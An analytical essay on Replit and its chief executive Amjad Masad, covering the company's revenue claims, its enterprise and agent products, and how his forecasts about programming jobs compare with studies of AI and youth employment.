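In October 2026 Masad declared Replit's partnership with Anthropic over and said that OpenAI's models consistently did better at vibe coding, according to the German news report *Streit um Partnerschaft* (2026). Insiders said the partnership was continuing. Replit was apparently still using Anthropic's models on 2 December, when the outage-tracking site Pingoru listed a fault with them that affected Replit Agent (*Anthropic Models Facing Issues*, 2026). That doesn't settle the dispute, because Replit could end the partnership and still buy the models. In early 2025 it was getting Claude through Google's cloud service.

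### Revenue, and the move into large companies

Replit raised $400 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $9 billion, three times its valuation six months earlier. In August the company said it was on track for $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year.

Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Replit would need about $83 million in December to meet the target. It could do that without taking in $1 billion during 2026. If monthly revenue rose steadily from, say, $20 million in January to $83 million in December, the year's total would be about $620 million.

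Platformer compares the $1 billion with $2.8 million "in revenue in all of 2024", which makes growth look about 350-fold. The $1 billion is an annualized figure, while the $2.8 million is presented as a full year's revenue and may instead be an annualized figure from before the agent. Suppose revenue was flat until July 2024 and then rose steadily to five times that level by December, roughly as Masad described. If $2.8 million was the year's total, Replit ended 2024 at about $7 million annualized. If it was the annualized rate before the agent, Replit took in about $5.6 million that year and ended it at about $14 million annualized. Replit has grown enormously in either case, but the 350-fold figure isn't reliable.

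Revenue also leaves out what Replit pays for models. When a customer on a fixed subscription gives the agent more work, Replit's costs rise, which helps explain why Replit sends easy tasks to a cheap model. Customers have trouble predicting their own costs too. Masad told Platformer that a single prompt might cost $10 or $20, or use up a month's credits, and that he had trained a model to estimate the price in advance.

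If Replit met its $1 billion revenue target entirely through $20 monthly subscriptions, it would have about 4.2 million subscribers, or 8% of its reported users. The real number is probably lower, because some customers pay $100 a month and large companies can pay far more.

Masad told Platformer that Replit's "big opportunity is in the enterprise". Replit says that people at 85% of the Fortune 500 build on its platform, though a handful of employees at each company could be enough to produce that figure. In October 2026, *Introducing Replit Solutions Partners* (Replit, 2026) announced a program for consultancies that help businesses adopt Replit's tools. It described personnel departments building their own onboarding tools and finance teams replacing messy spreadsheets. It also included a role for professional coders, describing designers who make software that "engineers can review and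 build on".

Selling to large companies makes commercial sense, but most of their office workers already have a computer, a salary and an IT department. Signing them up brings Replit closer to a billion software makers but does little to spread wealth beyond Silicon Valley.

### Fewer apps

In August 2026 Masad told Platformer that within three years people would use fewer apps and more agents, and the agents would use apps on their behalf. Perhaps half of the apps people still used would be ones they had made themselves. He said this forecast might sound "detrimental to Replit's business". At present someone with a problem makes an app and then uses it to solve the problem. Masad expects people to state the problem and have an agent solve it, and said he often uses Replit this way himself.

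If he is right, the goal of a billion software makers becomes harder to reach on any strict definition of a maker. A shop owner who would have built a stock-tracking app in 2026 might tell an agent in 2029 to keep the shelves full. The agent might write plenty of software to do it, but the owner would be in the same position as the person asking about groceries. Masad could reasonably say that the owner got the result the app was meant to provide, but he would then have to stop measuring his success by the number of software creators.

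The forecast may harm Replit less than it first appears to. Three months later, in *Introducing Replit Missions*, Replit (2026) launched a service in which a customer sets a goal and a budget, and a group of agents pursues the goal. One suggested goal is winning a company's first ten paying business customers. Replit tried the service itself by asking for a replacement for its application-monitoring software. The agents built and tested one in two days, within a budget of $3,000. Missions would let Replit charge for agents' work even when the customer doesn't want an app. The agents would still need somewhere to run their code, which Replit already provides, but the one-click publishing that set Replit apart would matter less.

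### The conflict of interest

Replit makes money when people who can't code believe they can make software anyway, so Masad has an obvious interest in telling them they needn't learn. The usual defense is that his advice also hurt Replit, which had built its following among learners and schools. It did hurt the company's reputation, but by March 2025 it probably cost Replit little money, because the company had already moved on to customers who weren't trying to learn to code.

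His earlier advice suited the business too, since Replit had its own Python course to promote. The best evidence that he meant it is that he kept giving it for months after the agent began bringing in customers who couldn't code.

Readers can judge Masad's arguments on their merits, even though he has a product to sell. His interest matters more when they have to take his word for something, such as how often customers publish their apps or whether Replit's engineers still read code. He deserves more trust when he says things that make Replit look worse, as when he called the agent's first version "kind of crappy" or admitted that Replit's hosting gave it no lasting protection against rivals. Replit could remove some of the doubt by publishing how many of its 50 million users still use something they built a year ago.

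## What he predicted for programming jobs

Masad has also made predictions about programmers' jobs. People often confuse four possible changes: programmers could write less code by hand, each company could employ fewer engineers, the total number of programming jobs could fall, and companies could offer fewer openings to beginners.

Any of these could happen without the others. Suppose ten companies employ 100 engineers each, for a total of 1,000 jobs. If agents let each company manage with 40 engineers, but the number of companies grows to 30, the total rises to 1,200. A company could also keep all its engineers and stop hiring graduates.

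Masad has clearly predicted less coding by hand and fewer engineers per company, but he has not predicted fewer programming jobs in total. In August 2026 he told Platformer, "Net net, there's going to be more jobs", but he was talking about the whole economy and didn't say how many would be in programming. He hasn't predicted fewer openings for beginners either, though he said he thought Anthropic was hiring fewer junior people.

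Masad's best-known forecast about programming jobs was narrower than the headline it got. *AI coding startup Replit CEO says companies soon won't need software developers* (Jones, 2025) reported remarks he made at a Semafor event on 21 May 2025. He was describing Y Combinator startups whose founders had expected to need a chief technology officer but had reached "month three" without hiring anyone. He didn't think they could yet run an entire company without hiring engineers, "but that might be a year, 18 months away."

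### How the forecasts turned out

| When he said it | Claim | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Replit Agent existed | An agent for people who can't code might not be possible this decade | End of the decade | Too cautious: Replit released one in September 2024 |
| Spring 2025 | Agents will be the next stage of programming in "maybe two" years | Spring 2027 | Already true at some leading companies |
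| Spring 2025 | A ten-person company worth $1 billion is "absolutely possible", "Even in the next year" | Spring 2026 | Hard to score, because he said only that it was possible |
| Spring 2025 | "At some point" an agent will work for a day or two on a problem | None | Roughly true, by Replit's account |
| 21 May 2025 | Startups might run without hiring engineers in "a year, 18 months" | 21 November 2026 | True of at least one small company; no evidence that it is common |
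| August 2026 | Companies will get smaller and lay people off, "100% sure" | None | Too early to tell |
| August 2026 | There will be more jobs and more companies overall | None | Too early to tell |
| August 2026 | Replit will have more employees in three years | August 2029 | Not yet due |

Masad has underestimated how fast the technology would advance at least as often as he has overestimated it. "I just didn't think it was going to come this fast," he told Semafor in January 2025. His forecast about long-running agents nearly came true when Replit's agents spent two days replacing the company's monitoring software, though he had pictured a single agent rather than a group.

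The billion-dollar forecast is harder to judge. Masad told Turing Post that he meant a company that looks "more like a small business than a venture-backed startup". He cited Cursor as an example of where things were heading, and thought it had reached a $10 billion valuation with about 50 people. That is $200 million per person, twice what a ten-person company would need to be worth $1 billion. On his figures, investors had already accepted a high enough valuation per person, and the open question was whether a company worth $1 billion would choose to stay so small.

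### Companies without engineers

GenAIPI, a company that sells AI training and certification, fits the May 2025 forecast. In *Chief AI Officer at GenAIPI on building a million-dollar business with Replit*, its founder told Asplund that he couldn't write a line of code. The company had about ten employees, none of them developers, and had taken in about $1 million that year from a product started in February. Its website, courses, tests and database ran on Replit.

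The interview probably dates from the second half of 2025, because Masad described Replit's separate development databases as new. If so, GenAIPI launched about three months before he said that startups weren't there yet.

The founder said he had built the first version in three days for $140, and estimated that a traditional team would have needed 12 to 18 months and $2 million to $3 million. The $140 doesn't include about 35 hours of his own work on that version, or the couple of hundred hours he had already spent practicing on Replit. Nobody else checked his estimate for a traditional team. He also trains other companies to use Replit, so he has a reason to praise it.

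He was hardly a typical beginner either. He had run a technology company for a decade, raised $13 million for it, and was used to discussing databases and scaling with engineers. Even so, he once lost three hours to a simple problem because the agent was working on the wrong part of the code. He expected many beginners to give up when that happened, and he spends 10 to 15 minutes of his seminar explaining what databases, logins and similar components do.

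GenAIPI shows that a company can reach $1 million in revenue without employing an engineer, but one case can't show how often that works, because founders who tried and failed are much less likely to give interviews about it. GenAIPI also had only hundreds of users, so it is weak evidence of whether a bank or a hospital could do the same. Masad told Turing Post that AI was making "multi-million dollar revenue per employee" possible, but GenAIPI's revenue was far lower, at roughly $100,000 per employee.

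It is also unclear whether GenAIPI took jobs from any programmers. For his previous company, the founder had to raise $500,000 to hire developers before he knew whether the idea would work. If he would otherwise have done the same for GenAIPI, Replit replaced the developers he would have hired. But he might have dropped the idea instead, in which case Replit replaced nobody, and the ten or so people he employs have jobs they wouldn't otherwise have had.

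The Y Combinator startups are weaker evidence, because three months is a short time to go without hiring and Masad was passing on what the founders had told him. Jones also reported that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, said a quarter of the startups in its winter 2025 group had generated nearly all their code with AI. That supports the claim about writing less code by hand, but a startup whose founders are engineers could fit Tan's description and still depend on engineers.

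### Replit's own staff

Replit halved its headcount in 2024, but the layoffs came four months before it released its agent, so they are poor evidence that agents replace programmers. Since then agents have taken over much of the coding. Platformer reported that the amount of code each Replit engineer shipped nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, and that lines of code contributed rose 5.8-fold. If the second figure is a company total and both measure the same thing, the number of people contributing code roughly doubled. They may well measure different things, so this is only a hint that Replit was hiring while its engineers became more productive.

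Masad expects Replit to grow because it can move into so many kinds of work, even though he predicts that companies in general will shrink. Both can be true, since a company in a fast-growing market can need more people even when each of them does more. But other chief executives could make the same exception for their own companies, and if enough of them were right, companies in general wouldn't shrink.

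Masad still hires beginners. He told Platformer that Replit had "a bunch of 16-year-old interns", one of them working on security, along with 18- and 19-year-olds taking time off from college. He cares little about school achievements and likes people who have built a startup, even a failed one. But he also wants energetic young people with no track record who are "learning AI inside out".

### What has happened to young workers

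Beginners in general have had a harder time. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records from the company ADP for a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. It sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could affect. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three.

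The paper's headline figure of 19% compares those two groups. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so employment in the exposed ones fell by less than 19%. The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

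Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than let more of them go. The decline was in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or rose where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, also found that hiring of young people fell more sharply in occupations exposed to AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the researchers combined administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of companies' AI use. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% after November 2022 in the most exposed occupations, against 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts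 to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed group.

But young people were also leaving permanent jobs less often. Departures fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Suppose a firm used to hire 20 young people a year and lose 20, and now hires 15 and loses 15. It employs as many people as before but hires five fewer each year. This fits the study's finding that total employment at firms using AI intensively didn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

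In November 2026, MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported that conclusion from a new Statistics Canada study. Earlier that year, Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* noted that Canadian businesses were hiring less whether or not the jobs were exposed to AI, and that almost 90% of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment. However, Signal49's own research found that employers adopting AI were more likely to cut junior roles.

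### Software developers

None of those figures is specifically about programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their gap remained when they excluded computer occupations, so programmers alone can't explain it.

The evidence on programmers themselves is thinner, but it shows a similar split by age. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, January 2026), written for Statistics Canada, covers jobs up to December 2025. Employment of programmers had grown about as fast as employment in other jobs, but mostly among people aged 30 to 49. The number of programmers under 30 had stagnated.

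A Swedish study of the whole workforce up to June 2025 compared occupations within the same employer. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6.5% in occupations exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. The economist Magnus Lodefalk said the decline was especially clear in fields such as software development and customer service.

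The least encouraging figures for programmers come from *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026), by France's national statistics institute, Insee. It described a two-year downturn in computer programming employment in both France and the United States, even as the value of the industry's output rose. Insee suggested that the downturn had mostly affected young entrants. But these figures cover everyone employed in the industry, including salespeople at software firms, and leave out the many programmers who work for banks and shops.

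### Other reasons for hiring fewer young people

A company that wants to save money can stop hiring more easily than it can lay people off, so newcomers suffer early in almost any slowdown. ChatGPT came out while interest rates were rising and employers were still adjusting after the pandemic. Mehdi and Frenette also pointed to rapid changes in Canada's population and trade tensions with the United States. In Sweden, a weaker economy was the main cause of the overall drop in job advertisements.

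Remote work may have contributed too. In *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, Dobson (2026) reported research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. A graduate who needs frequent help is harder to train remotely.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The gap they found remained when they accounted for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the gap shrank when they accounted for education and was larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. They don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. AI probably explains some of the fall in young people's hiring, but nobody can yet say how much.

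### Whether cheaper software means more engineers

The total number of engineers may not fall even if each project needs fewer of them, because people may want more software once it is cheaper. If companies order 100 projects a year, and each takes ten months of an engineer's time at $10,000 a month, the projects cost $100,000 each and require 1,000 months of work in total. If agents cut the work to four months per project, the price could fall to $40,000 each.

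If companies order 200 projects at the new price, they need only 800 months of work, and a fifth of the jobs disappear. If they order 300, they need 1,200 months, and the number of jobs grows by a fifth. At 250 projects, the number of jobs stays the same, and companies spend $10 million in total, as before. Engineering jobs grow only if companies spend more in total on engineers' work, even though each project needs less of it.

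The agents also cost money. If they add $10,000 to each project, the price falls only to $50,000, and customers have to spend $12.5 million for engineers to regain the work they lost.

Companies may also keep the savings. Genre and Parpais reported on a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years but didn't expect to cut their selling prices significantly. The survey covered far more than software firms, so it is weak evidence about software prices. A company that builds software for its own use can also approve more projects as soon as its engineers can finish them faster, even if no one cuts prices.

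Insee's figures suggest that demand hasn't grown fast enough so far, at least in the programming industry, where output rose while employment fell. That could change as agents make software cheaper still. But Masad's hope for a billion software makers makes it harder to be optimistic about engineers. If a property manager can build her own booking system, the world gets more software without more work for engineers. His forecast of more jobs overall could still come true, with many of the new jobs going to people like her.

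### Who trains the next senior engineers

Some critics of cutting junior jobs worry less about the total number of jobs than about where experienced engineers will come from. In August 2025, Amazon Web Services chief executive Matt Garman argued that replacing junior staff with AI was foolish because they cost little, they take readily to AI tools, and without them a company would have nobody experienced ten years later. Canadian HR Reporter's *How AI is closing the door on entry-level workers* (2026) reported similar expert warnings of a "crisis" if the supply of future leaders dries up.

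This is a good reason for the industry to train beginners, but a weaker one for any single company. An employer that spends two years training a graduate may lose her to a competitor that did none of the training, so every company has some incentive to leave the training to others. The argument would also weaken if agents became able to do senior engineers' work. Masad has interns, which suggests that he, at least, still sees value in hiring people early in their careers.

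### Layoffs and retraining

Masad is more confident about layoffs than about almost any of his other predictions. In June 2026 DG Trésor, the French Treasury, found that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and information technology, but warned that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons. A company's claim that AI caused its layoffs is therefore not enough to confirm his forecast.

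Masad generally advises workers to be adaptable and keep learning. But he told Platformer that it was "cruel" to tell people in their fifties that a skill they had practiced for 20 or 30 years no longer mattered and that they should go back to school or learn something new on weekends. He recalled that people used to tell miners, and later laid-off reporters, to learn to code.

Masad objects to leaving people to arrange their own retraining, not to retraining itself, and said that if training is the answer, "there needs to be a program around that." He thinks the government should act on the problem but isn't thinking about it. He said he was no expert, and he didn't propose who should pay or what people should train for.

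Masad's sympathy was for people in their fifties, but so far the employment studies have found the harm among people in their twenties. A program for laid-off workers wouldn't help a graduate who has never been hired. Older programmers could still lose more if the layoffs Masad expects arrive, because many have mortgages, families, and fewer years left to earn money in a second career.
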